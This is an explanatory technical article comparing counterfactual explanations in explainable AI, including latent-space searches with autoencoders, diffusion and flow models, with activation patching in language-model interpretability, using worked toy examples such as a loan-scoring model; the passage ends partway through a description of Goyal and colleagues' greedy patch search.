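# Latent-space and representation-level counterfactual explanations compared with activation patching

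## What counterfactual explanations and activation patching each do

A counterfactual explanation explains a machine-learning model's output by giving a slightly changed version of the input that the model classifies differently. Activation patching is an experiment on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers or vectors it computes between input and output. The researcher replaces an activation's value in one run with its value from a run on another input, and measures how much the output changes. Counterfactual explanations belong to explainable AI, where the typical reader is someone affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant. Activation patching belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm the parts of a trained network carry out, and its users are mostly researchers who study language models.

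Counterfactual explanations and activation patching both compare what a model did with what it would have done had something been different. A network can be written in two stages as $y = g(f(x))$, where $f$ turns the input $x$ into an internal representation $h$ and $g$ turns $h$ into the output $y$. A counterfactual explanation changes $x$ and runs both stages, while activation patching keeps $x$ the same, overwrites part of $h$, and runs only $g$ on the result.

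A made-up loan model has two inputs, income $x_1$ and existing debt $x_2$, both in units of £10,000. Its internal representation has two activations, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - 1)$, so $h_2$ counts only debt above £10,000. The output is a score, $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, and the lender approves anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £20,000 has $h = (3, 1)$ and scores 1, so the lender refuses the loan.

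### Searching for a changed input

Most later work on counterfactual explanations starts from a formula that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, put forward. In the notation above, the counterfactual $x'$ solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(g(f(x')) - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output (for a classifier, the target class) and $d$ is a distance between the two inputs. The squared term penalises a prediction that misses the target, and the weight $\lambda$ fixes how much a miss costs relative to a large change. In practice one solves for $x'$ at some value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. This is ordinary training turned round: the weights of the network stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the input. Wachter and colleagues start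 each search from several random points, since any one search can get stuck in a local minimum, and they suggest that the different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

For the refused applicant, take $y' = 3$ and two features of equal spread. While $\lambda$ is below 1/8, any change adds more to the distance term than it removes from the score-error term, so the best $x'$ is the original $x$. At $\lambda = 1$, the best $x'$ has £8,750 less debt and a score of 2.75. At $\lambda = 10$, it has £9,875 less debt and a score of 2.975. As $\lambda$ grows further, the reduction approaches £10,000, which gives the explanation that the applicant would have got the loan with a debt of £10,000 instead of £20,000.

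Income does not move at all in this solution, and the reason is the distance function. The one that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a value of feature $k$ and that feature's median. Dividing by it makes changes cheap in features that vary a lot anyway. Sums of absolute values also tend to concentrate a change in a few features. With squared differences instead, the loan search would spread the change out, adding £4,000 of income and removing £8,000 of debt.

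A poor choice of distance can produce counterfactuals with impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the plain squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade-point average of −1.6. The grade-point scale is much shorter than the exam scale, so even a change that went past the end of it added little to the distance. After they rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, the search returned a grade-point average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1, which a student could have.

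### What makes a counterfactual good

Researchers now usually score counterfactuals on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. A counterfactual is valid if the model assigns it to the target class. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) give standard formulas for proximity and sparsity. Proximity is the distance $\lVert x - x' \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute changes, and sparsity is the number of features that differ. A counterfactual is plausible if it lies close to the data manifold, the region of input space that contains realistic inputs. As Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CEL*, the 2017 formulation aimed mainly at validity and proximity, though its preferred distance brings in some sparsity.

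These criteria can conflict. Proximity works against validity because a point near the original tends to get a similar prediction, as the guide to the R package *counterfactuals* (2023) notes. Sparsity can also conflict with proximity, as the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes. In the loan model, the change to both features covers a straight-line distance of about 0.89, while the change to debt alone covers 1. Furman and colleagues benchmarked 14 methods on 18 datasets, and no method was best on everything. The 2017 method was among those that found the closest counterfactuals for classifiers, but these counterfactuals could fall in regions with little real data.

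These scores may not reflect how good an explanation is. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals and found that seven common metrics, including sparsity and proximity, correlated only weakly with the ratings, in a pattern that changed from dataset to dataset. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, but a metric would need a strong correlation to stand in for human judgement.

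Plausibility matters most for images, where the plain objective tends to find adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that flip the prediction but are too faint for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues already noted that the standard definition of such an example is "a counterfactual by a different name". *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the nearest $x'$ that the model puts in the target class and whose probability density among real members of that class is at least some threshold $\varepsilon$. Nobody knows that density exactly, so most methods that pursue plausibility approximate it with a generative model.

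The explanation does not include $h$. The search may use gradients that pass through $f$ and $g$, but its result is a statement about inputs. Wachter and colleagues count this as a merit, since a layperson can use the statement without understanding the network's internal state. The statement is also partial. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a different counterfactual might have changed it.

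### Copying an activation from a second run

Activation patching needs a second input from the start. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model should continue with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". The experiment takes three forward passes, that is, three runs of the model from input to output:

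1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output. Most papers call this the corrupted run. Counterfactual run is a better name here, since the prompt is a perfectly good sentence.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one chosen component with the value stored in the first pass. Everything downstream of that component then computes as usual.

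If the third pass yields "Paris", the chosen activation carried enough of the difference between the two landmarks to switch the answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a case with a single patch in a browser tool for non-experts. The user copies the state at layer 20 from the word "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run, and the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Researchers repeat the third pass for every layer, word position or attention head (a component that moves information between word positions) to map the effects.

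Activation patching can give a different answer from a counterfactual search, as the loan model shows. The source input, which supplies the activations, is an approved applicant with an income of £60,000 and a debt of £15,000. Her representation is $h = (6, 0.5)$ and her score is 5. Copying her $h_1$ into the refused applicant's run raises the score to $6 - 2 = 4$, an approval. Copying her $h_2$ instead raises it to $3 - 1 = 2$, still a refusal. Patching therefore assigns three quarters of the gap between the two applicants' scores to the income activation, whereas the counterfactual search lowered the refused applicant's debt. Both results are correct, because the smallest change that reverses a decision need not involve the activation that accounts for most of the difference between two particular applicants' scores.

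What a patching experiment can find depends largely on the second input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the Colosseum prompt. Activations from an Italian version of the sentence show where the model stores the language of the text. Activations from "The Louvre is in" show where it processes the landmark, and a pair of prompts that ask for the city and the country shows where it selects the attribute. A component that responds the same way to both prompts will show no effect, however much the model needs it. A null result therefore does not establish that the component is irrelevant, just as a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not establish that race is irrelevant.

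### Noising, denoising and the logit difference

The three passes above use denoising, which copies clean activations into the counterfactual run to see what restores the clean answer. Noising copies counterfactual activations into the clean run to see what breaks the clean answer. Researchers commonly take a denoising effect as evidence that a component is sufficient and a noising effect as evidence that it is necessary. In the loan model the direction makes no difference, because $g$ adds its two activations. Real networks are not additive, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two directions as symmetric. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for ranking components by importance.

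To put a number on the effect, researchers mostly use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. For the answers $r$ = "Paris" and $r'$ = "Rome",

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$

and Zhang and Nanda normalise the denoising effect as

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

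A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. For noising, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives the matching formula, with $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}$ in the numerator and the same denominator, so 1 means complete disruption.

Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's removes the effect of components that raise both equally, for instance by favouring city names in general. Logits also suit transformers, the standard design for language models, because a transformer's components add their outputs together, and each addition shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Probabilities are a less consistent measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or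 by 40, depending on the starting probability.

They also warn that the logit difference can give a false positive. Suppose it is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the counterfactual run. A patch that damages the model so much that it has no preference between Paris and Rome brings the difference to 0. This gives a normalised score of 0.5, even though the patch has restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

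### Other names, and two meanings of "latent space"

Activation patching goes by several names. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define an interchange intervention as running a model on a "base" input while fixing some of its variables to the values they would take under a "source" input. This is activation patching in more general terms. The term "causal tracing" has more than one meaning. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) for a variant that replaces the second sentence with noise. They added random noise to the model's encoding of the subject's name, then restored single internal states from the undisturbed run. Others use the term for denoising in general, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise dropping it.

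Different variants of activation patching can give different findings. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment on the language model GPT-2 XL, random noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when they used a second real prompt instead of noise.

The two literatures use "latent" for different objects. Sevellec and colleagues use "latent space" for the coordinates of a variational autoencoder, a generative model separate from the classifier under study. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector $z$, and its decoder turns vectors back into images. Zhang and Nanda use "latent activations" for the explained network's own internal representation, $h$. Moving a point in a generative latent space and decoding it produces a new input, which then passes through the whole of $g(f(x))$. Editing $h$ produces no new input, and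 in a large network there may be no input that would produce the edited state.

The procedures in their basic forms differ at these points:

| | Counterfactual explanation | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| What is edited | The input $x$ | Part of the internal representation $h$ |
| Where the new value comes from | An optimiser's search | The same network's run on a source input |
| Search for a minimal edit | Yes, under a chosen distance | No; the researcher picks a similar second input by hand |
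| What is reported | A changed input | An effect size for each component |
| Question | What would change the answer? | Which component carries the difference? |

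## Searching a generative model's latent space for a plausible counterfactual

A search that edits an image directly can meet the 2017 objective with an unrecognisable image. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, ran such a search on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They first trained the classifier on adversarial examples, which usually makes its counterfactuals easier to recognise. They then searched for a change to an image of a 5 that would make the classifier label it a 1. The result was a noisy image that resembled neither a 1 nor any other digit.

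Searching over pixels can change a classifier's output without visibly changing the image, partly because there are so many pixels. Take a hypothetical classifier whose score for "1" over "5" changes by 0.5, on average, for each unit of change in a pixel. If the search shifts all 784 pixels by 0.02, each in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 784 × 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 7.8. That is enough to change the output from a 98% probability of "5" to a 98% probability of "1", even though no single pixel has changed noticeably.

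The training data also determine the classifier's behavior only near real digits. Theobald and colleagues describe each class as an isolated island in the space of all images, and the boundary between two classes can run anywhere through the empty space around them. The nearest point across the boundary is then usually one where no real image lies. A stronger distance penalty doesn't help, because the adversarial image is closer to the original than any real 1 is. In this experiment, any penalty weight above 0.001 kept the search from reaching the target class.

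### Moving z and decoding the result

REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches over the short vector $z$ of a variational autoencoder and leaves it to the decoder to draw the image. Write $E$ for the encoder, $G$ for the decoder and $C(x) = g(f(x))$ for the whole classifier. The loss, as Theobald and colleagues restate it, is

$$\mathcal{L}(z') = \ell\bigl(C(G(z')),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, d\bigl(x, G(z')\bigr)$$

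where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the target class $y'$ a low probability. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the distance, whereas in the 2017 formula it multiplies the prediction error. The search has four steps:

1. Encode the original input to get a starting point, $z' = E(x)$.
2. Decode $z'$ and pass the decoded input $G(z')$ through the classifier.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $z'$, through both the classifier and the decoder, and move $z'$ a little way downhill.
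4. Repeat until the classifier gives the target class a high enough probability, and return $G(z')$.

Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $G$ at $z'$, and let $v$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoded input. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $z'$ by $-\eta J^\top v$, so the decoded input changes by about $-\eta J J^\top v$. The columns of $J$ span the changes that the decoder can make, so multiplying by $JJ^\top$ discards any pixel noise in $v$ that the decoder cannot produce. In a direct search, this noise leads to adversarial examples.

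The decoder can still produce images that are not digits. Theobald and colleagues ran REVISE on the same MNIST classifier and got images that were generally better and less noisy, but one was ambiguous and another was an arbitrary symbol that the classifier classified as a 1. Their explanation is that a variational autoencoder gives most of its latent space to images like those in the training set and confines the strange images between classes to thin layers. As the search moves from one digit to another, it enters such a layer, where the target probability jumps to almost 1, and stops there. Averaging the predictions of 50 classifiers made little difference.

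Theobald and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier on $z$ instead of on images. This makes transitions between classes smoother and the gradient up to ten times faster to compute. With an ensemble of these classifiers, the method produced realistic digits. But it only explains classifiers trained this way, so, as they acknowledge, it cannot be used to inspect an existing model.

Another, smaller problem with using an autoencoder is that $G(E(x))$ only approximates $x$, so some of the difference between the original and the counterfactual comes from imperfect reconstruction and has nothing to do with the classifier.

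### Other ways of moving through the latent space

Latent-CF is REVISE without the distance term. Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, start at $E(x)$ and follow the gradient until the classifier's probability for the target class comes within a tolerance of some value $p$, for which they use 0.5. Only the starting point keeps the result near the original. They tested it on a classifier that tells fours from nines, against several searches over pixels:

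| Method | Pixels changed | Per-pixel density score (higher is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search, no distance term | 96.9% | 0.105 | 0.32 |
| Pixel search with clipping | 60.0% | 0.112 | 0.39 |
| Pixel search with the 2017 distance | 46.5% | 0.131 | 0.41 |
| Prototype | 15.5% | 0.129 | 7.30 |
| Latent-CF | 29.7% | 0.133 | 1.38 |

Prototype searches over pixels using five loss terms, one of which pulls the image towards the average encoding of nearby target-class examples. The density score measures how common each pixel's value is among real members of the target class, averaged over pixels. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended does almost as well on this score as a latent search, though the score has a weakness discussed below.

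The Latent-CF paper also explains a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. One borrower had an income of \$51,000, a credit score of 589 and a loan of \$22,000, and the model gave a 94.6% probability of default. The plain input search raised the income to \$79,500 and the credit score to 654. Latent-CF left the income almost unchanged, at \$52,300, and raised the credit score to 656. Both searches cut the loan to about \$13,000. Latent-CF also raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%, which is odd advice for a borrower. Presumably the autoencoder had learned that the features vary together, so changing some of them also changed the rate.

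C-CHVAE (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) searches the latent space without gradients. It draws random points from a ball around $E(x)$, decodes them and checks the classifier's predictions. If the classifier assigns none of them to the target class, the method enlarges the ball and draws again. This works for any classifier that returns predictions, including tree-based models that have no useful gradient. The search takes more computation as the latent space gains dimensions, because doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024.

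*Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Shao and Kersting, 2022) describes CLUE (Antorán et al., 2020) as a method that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder to interpret a model's uncertainty. The search lowers that uncertainty instead of raising the probability of a chosen class, so the result shows how the input could change to make the prediction more certain. The prediction itself may stay the same, in which case the result is not a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense.

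Latent searches can also get stuck before they find a counterfactual. Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022) cite earlier reports of this in *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*. When Theobald and colleagues used REVISE with the ensemble to turn a 3 into an 8, the search spent more than 200 steps at a local maximum and then returned an unrealistic image.

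LAPACE avoids the problem by fixing the destination in advance. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, train an autoencoder in which every class has its own clusters, five per class in their main experiments. They use the labels that the classifier predicts, not the true ones, so the clusters reflect the classifier's view of the data. For a target-class cluster with centre $z_c$, the method walks along a straight line,

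$$z_\tau = (1 - \tau)\,E(x) + \tau\, z_c, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

decodes the points on the way and checks each one with the classifier. The first point that flips the prediction is the closest counterfactual on that line, and later points trade closeness for plausibility. A user can also rule out certain changes, and the method then corrects each point by gradient descent through the decoder.

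On four tabular datasets, LAPACE gave the most plausible counterfactuals of the six methods that Jiang and colleagues compared. The cluster centres also kept their predicted class on all the retrained classifiers, and small perturbations of the input didn't change them. The drawback is that at $\tau = 1$ every applicant gets the same few typical approved applicants, regardless of their own features. The method also relies on a well-trained autoencoder. It was weaker on datasets with many categorical features. On census data, a classifier trained on the autoencoder's synthetic records was about 13 percentage points less accurate than one trained on real records.

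### Diffusion and flow methods

For photographs, the reconstruction errors of a small autoencoder can obscure the explanation, so most recent methods use stronger generators, such as diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a counterfactual, a diffusion-based method adds noise to the original image and removes it step by step, pushing the image towards the target class at each step. Sevellec and colleagues summarise the main variants. DiME computes the push from the classifier's gradient on a denoised image, which requires a full inner denoising run at every step. FastDiME estimates the denoised image in one step and runs about 20 times faster. ACE starts with an adversarial attack on the classifier and uses denoising to turn the attack into a visible, realistic change.

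Flow models learn a velocity field that carries points from one distribution to another. LeapFactual uses such a field to carry an image's encoding back to a simple Gaussian distribution, conditioned on the original class, and then forward, conditioned on the target class. CounterFlow (Sevellec and colleagues, 2026) moves images directly from the source class to the target class. Its training pairs each source image with the target-class image in the batch that is closest to it in an autoencoder's latent space. Training fits the field to the straight line between the two images, and a second loss term favours movement towards the classifier's target class. To explain a new image, CounterFlow follows the field from start to finish in pixel space, without the autoencoder.

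On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, every CounterFlow image reached the target class, compared with 16% for FastDiME. In most of the trajectories that Sevellec and colleagues show, the prediction flips early, and the remaining steps only make the image look more like the target class. This matters more for explanation than the success rate does, because someone who sees only the final image can't tell which changes flipped the classifier and which came afterwards.

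These generators need training on each dataset. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) avoids this by searching in the latent space of large pretrained image generators, at resolutions of up to 1024 by 1024 pixels. In the flow version, the state at time $t$ mixes the encoded image $z_0$ with noise $\epsilon$, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, and the generator predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - z_0$. Subtracting $t v$ from $z_t$ gives an estimate of $z_0$ in a single step. The method decodes this estimate and passes it to a smoothed copy of the classifier, trained to imitate the original, because the original's gradients tend to produce adversarial noise. The search therefore avoids the original classifier's irregularities, some of which a developer may want to find.

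### A plausible answer can misdescribe the classifier

All of these methods make counterfactuals more plausible by restricting the changes a search can make, but the restriction can alter the explanation. Suppose that every real input lies on the curve $(t, t^2)$. The query is $(1, 1)$, and the classifier outputs yes when the second coordinate is at least 4, ignoring the first. A perfect autoencoder for these data has one latent coordinate, $t$, and its decoder is $G(t) = (t, t^2)$.

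A search over inputs goes straight up to $(1, 4)$, at distance 3. This point is unrealistic, because any real input with a first coordinate of 1 also has a second coordinate of 1. A search over $t$ stops at $t = 2$ and returns $(2, 4)$, which is realistic and lies at distance $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$. The first coordinate changes because of the decoder. At $t = 1$ the decoder's derivatives are $J = (1, 2)^\top$, and the direction that raises the classifier's score is $(0, 1)$. Multiplying this direction by $JJ^\top$ gives $(2, 4)$, so at the start the first coordinate changes by half a unit for each unit of change in the second.

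The classifier accepts $(1, 4)$ and rejects $(2, 1)$, so only the second coordinate affects its decision here. Anyone who reads "$(2, 4)$ instead of $(1, 1)$" would conclude that both coordinates matter. That may be fair for a person planning what to do next, because people who reach 4 on the second coordinate do have 2 on the first. But if the first coordinate were a stand-in for race, an auditor who relied on the latent search would wrongly accuse the model of using it.

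The opposite mistake is also possible. The classifier could have a second rule that outputs yes whenever an input lies at least 1 above the curve, that is, when $x_2 - x_1^2 \ge 1$. No real input triggers this rule, but a search over inputs finds an input that does, at about $(0.59, 1.35)$, only 0.54 from the query. A latent search stays on the curve, so it still returns $(2, 4)$ and misses the second rule. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) warns of this situation, in which a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones.

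Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it is likely under the distribution of real inputs in the target class, and faithful if it is likely under the distribution of inputs that the model has learned to associate with that class. The two distributions agree if the model has learned the data well. They differ in the example because the classifier accepts any first coordinate, including values that are unlikely in the data.

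Pawelczyk and colleagues search over one chosen feature, let a generative model adjust the others, and split the cost into a direct part for the chosen feature and an indirect part for the others. This separates what a person would change from what would change along with it, but it doesn't show which features the classifier uses. In the example, choosing the second coordinate splits the squared distance of 10 into a direct cost of 9 and an indirect cost of 1. Suppose we instead choose the first coordinate, raise it from 1 to 2 and let the second follow to 4. The counterfactual is the same, but the direct cost is now 1 and belongs to the coordinate that the classifier ignores.

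### Making the model answer for implausible counterfactuals

ECCCo, which Altmeyer and colleagues published in 2024, looks for counterfactuals that fit what the classifier has learned. It searches over inputs, without a separate generative model, and penalizes inputs with high energy. The energy for the target class is the negative of the classifier's raw score, $\mathcal{E}(x, y') = -C(x)_{y'}$, so a low-energy input is typical of that class under the model. According to Altmeyer and colleagues, ECCCo's counterfactuals are plausible if and only if the model has learned representations that agree with the data.

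On the curve, the classifier's score does not depend on the first coordinate, so $(1, 4)$ and $(2, 4)$ have the same energy. The distance term therefore determines the choice between them, and ECCCo leaves the first coordinate at 1. It may push the second beyond 4 if that raises the score. The result is as unrealistic as before, but the user now has reason to attribute this to the classifier rather than the explanation method.

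Counterfactual training, the 2026 proposal, acts on that diagnosis by changing the classifier. In each round of training, the procedure picks some inputs, assigns each a random target class and runs a counterfactual search against the current model. It compares the finished counterfactuals with real members of the target class through the term

$$\mathcal{E}(x^+, y') - \mathcal{E}(x'_{\text{CE}}, y')$$

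where $x^+$ is a real member and $x'_{\text{CE}}$ a counterfactual. Minimising the term lowers the energy of real inputs and raises that of the counterfactuals, until the search has to produce something realistic to succeed. Unfinished counterfactuals, as long as they have moved only a little from the original, double as adversarial examples: the model learns to keep its original answer on them. In the $(t, t^2)$ example, training would have to separate $(1, 4)$ from $(2, 4)$, and it could only do so by making the score depend on the first coordinate.

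Altmeyer and colleagues tested this on nine datasets against the same kind of network with ordinary training, using counterfactuals generated by ECCCo. Their headline figure, a fall in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from one synthetic dataset of concentric circles and one of two measures, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a batch of counterfactuals with a batch of real inputs. On the four real tabular datasets, the discrepancy fell by 25% to 63%. The other measure, the average distance to real members of the target class, fell by about 10% on three of them and did not change on the fourth. On MNIST, the average distance fell by 6%, and the discrepancy was too noisy to show an effect.

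The benefit on real data is moderate, and the baseline was deliberately simple. Robustness to adversarial attacks improved throughout, which fits the idea that implausible counterfactuals and adversarial examples come from the same weakness. This approach doesn't help with a classifier that is already in use and can't be retrained, but ECCCo or a plain input search still shows what that classifier responds to, even if the result looks odd.

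### Changes too faint to see

Using a generative model doesn't guarantee a visible change. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on synthetic squares, photographs of faces and images of tissue samples. Although the title refers to foundation models, the methods in this comparison explained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. For the face task, they trained it to detect blond hair on pictures in which hair colour and sex almost always went together.

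To catch adversarial flips, Bender and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first and counted how many of the flips it reproduced. On faces, it reproduced 20% of DiME's flips, 29% of FastDiME's and 33% of ACE's. They also show all the results for sixteen randomly chosen faces, where DiME and ACE flip most predictions through low-contrast changes. The DiME and ACE percentages come from a single run each because these methods take days of computing time, but the pictures are consistent with them.

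A likely reason is that a face with a faint pattern on it is still a realistic face, so a model of realistic faces is unlikely to reject it, even though it isn't a realistic *blond* face. Plausibility therefore has to mean closeness to real members of the target class, which is why Sevellec and colleagues use a constraint that refers to the density of that class. Theobald and colleagues mention a simpler test, which is to ask an expert whether the new image belongs to the intended class.

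A second network can miss some bad counterfactuals because networks with the same training data can share blind spots. It confirmed 96.5% of the flips made by SCE, another gradient-based method in the comparison, yet SCE often painted masks and textures that no real face has. For this reason Bender and colleagues give most weight to a practical test. They generate counterfactuals, have a teacher pick out those that changed only an irrelevant feature, retrain the classifier on these with their original labels, and measure how much of its remaining error disappears on balanced test images. On faces the figure was 35.5% for DiDAE, their own method, which edits the embedding of a frozen vision model and decodes it. SCE reached 23.4%, DiME 16.0% and FastDiME 13.1%. On the synthetic squares SCE did better, with 90.6% to DiDAE's 77.0%. It is hard to score well on this test with meaningless patterns,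 since they teach the classifier nothing. But a batch of counterfactuals can help repair a model even if some of the individual explanations in it are misleading.

### Measuring plausibility

Many comparisons of counterfactual methods rely on automatic measures of plausibility, which can give conflicting results even in the simplest cases. One such case consists of four real members of the yes class, which lie on the curve at $(-3, 9)$, $(-2, 4)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 9)$.

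**Reconstruction error** is the distance between a counterfactual and its own reconstruction, $\lVert x' - G(E(x')) \rVert$. The contrastive explanations method includes it in its loss as an autoencoder term. With an autoencoder that maps each point to the nearest point on the curve, $(1, 4)$ has an error of 0.97 and $(2, 4)$ has an error of 0. But $(10, 100)$ also has an error of 0, although no real input is near it, because the error measures whether the decoder can produce a point, not how common such points are. It is also nearly useless for judging a latent search, because the decoder generates everything the search returns, including the symbol that REVISE returned in place of a real 1.

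Shao and Kersting object that a reconstruction loss is only a proxy for the density, which a variational autoencoder cannot compute exactly. They instead use a sum-product network, a model built from weighted sums and products of simple distributions, because its density can be computed exactly and quickly. Their method takes one gradient step towards the target class and another towards higher density. On MNIST, it produced clean, smooth digits, while the contrastive explanations method produced noisy ones.

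The per-pixel density score of Balasubramanian and colleagues treats each feature separately. The point $(3, 4)$ would score well because both values occur in the yes class, even though no real input combines them. Similarly, an image can score well if every pixel has a value common for that pixel, even if the whole doesn't look like a real image. This may be why the pixel search with the 2017 distance scored so close to Latent-CF.

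**Nearest-neighbour distance** is easy to understand, and it separates the two answers because $(2, 4)$ is at distance 0 from a real yes and the unrealistic $(1, 4)$ is at distance 1. But it depends heavily on units. If the first coordinate were in units ten times as large, the distance for $(1, 4)$ would drop to 0.1. A single mislabelled record also makes every point near it look plausible. And if the measure includes inputs from all classes, an adversarial example passes easily because it is very close to the original.

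In one of their two measures, Altmeyer and colleagues average the distance over the whole target class. This reduces the influence of odd records, but when a class has several separate clusters, the empty space between them can score as well as the clusters do. For example, if distance is the sum of absolute differences, the average from $(1, 4)$ to the four real members is $(1 + 3 + 7 + 9)/4 = 5$. The average from $(2, 4)$, which is itself a real member, is $(0 + 4 + 6 + 10)/4$, which is also 5.

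**The local outlier factor** compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. If $N(x')$ is the set of the $k$ nearest real inputs and $\rho$ is a local density, computed from the distances to nearby points, then

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x') = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N(x')} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x')}$$

A value near 1 means the point is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a much larger value marks an outlier. Because the comparison is local, it works for data that are dense in some regions and sparse in others. For the same reason, it does not measure rarity, and a counterfactual in a sparse region scores about 1 if its few neighbours are equally isolated. The result also depends on $k$ and the distance measure.

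The local outlier factor also does not show whether a point belongs to the target class, unless it is computed on that class alone. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it stayed near 1 along entire LAPACE paths, including the part before the prediction flipped. Some methods now optimise the factor directly. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that edits one feature at a time, and its reward includes a term that shrinks as a point becomes more of an outlier. A good local outlier factor is weak evidence that such a method's counterfactuals are plausible, because the method was trained to produce one.

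## Copying internal features from a second input until the prediction changes

A second real input can supply plausible features without a generative model. Goyal, Wu and colleagues explained image classifiers by copying internal features from one photograph's run into another's in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019). In one example, the network labels a bird a crested auklet, and the user wants to know why it did not choose red-faced cormorant. The method takes a photograph that the network labels a red-faced cormorant and finds that copying the features around that bird's beak moves the first photograph's prediction towards cormorant.

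The method that Goyal and colleagues present as a counterfactual explanation uses activation patching. They split the network into the same two stages as the loan model, $g(f(x))$, where $f$ turns an image into a grid of $n$ cells, each holding a vector that describes one region. Copying a cell from the source image's run into the original image's run, and then running $g$, is a single noising patch. They add a search for the smallest patch that changes the prediction.

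### The smallest patch that changes the answer

Let $I$ be the original image, $I'$ a source image that the network already assigns to the target class $c'$, and $f(I)$ a matrix with one row per cell. The patched features are

$$f(I^*) = (\mathbf{1} - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

The vector $a$ has an entry for each cell, 1 to replace the cell and 0 to keep it, and $\circ$ multiplies each row by its entry. The permutation matrix $P$ reorders the source image's cells, so that a beak at the top left of one photograph can replace a beak at the centre of another. The method passes the patched features straight to $g$ and never makes an image $I^*$, although the notation suggests that it does.

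Setting $a$ to all ones would copy the whole source image and explain nothing, so Goyal and colleagues ask for as few copied cells as possible:

$$\min_{P,\,a} \lVert a \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that } g \text{ predicts } c' \text{ from } f(I^*), \quad a_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

This is called the minimum-edit counterfactual problem. It has the same form as the 2017 objective, with the number of copied cells as the distance. Solving it exactly takes too long because a 7-by-7 grid allows 49 × 49 = 2,401 ways to copy one cell, about 2.8 million ways to copy two and about 2 billion ways to copy three.

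Goyal and colleagues therefore use a greedy search:

1. Run $f$ once on each image and store the features.
2. For every pair of an original cell and a source cell, make the copy and run $g$.
3. Keep the copy that gives the target class the highest log-probability.
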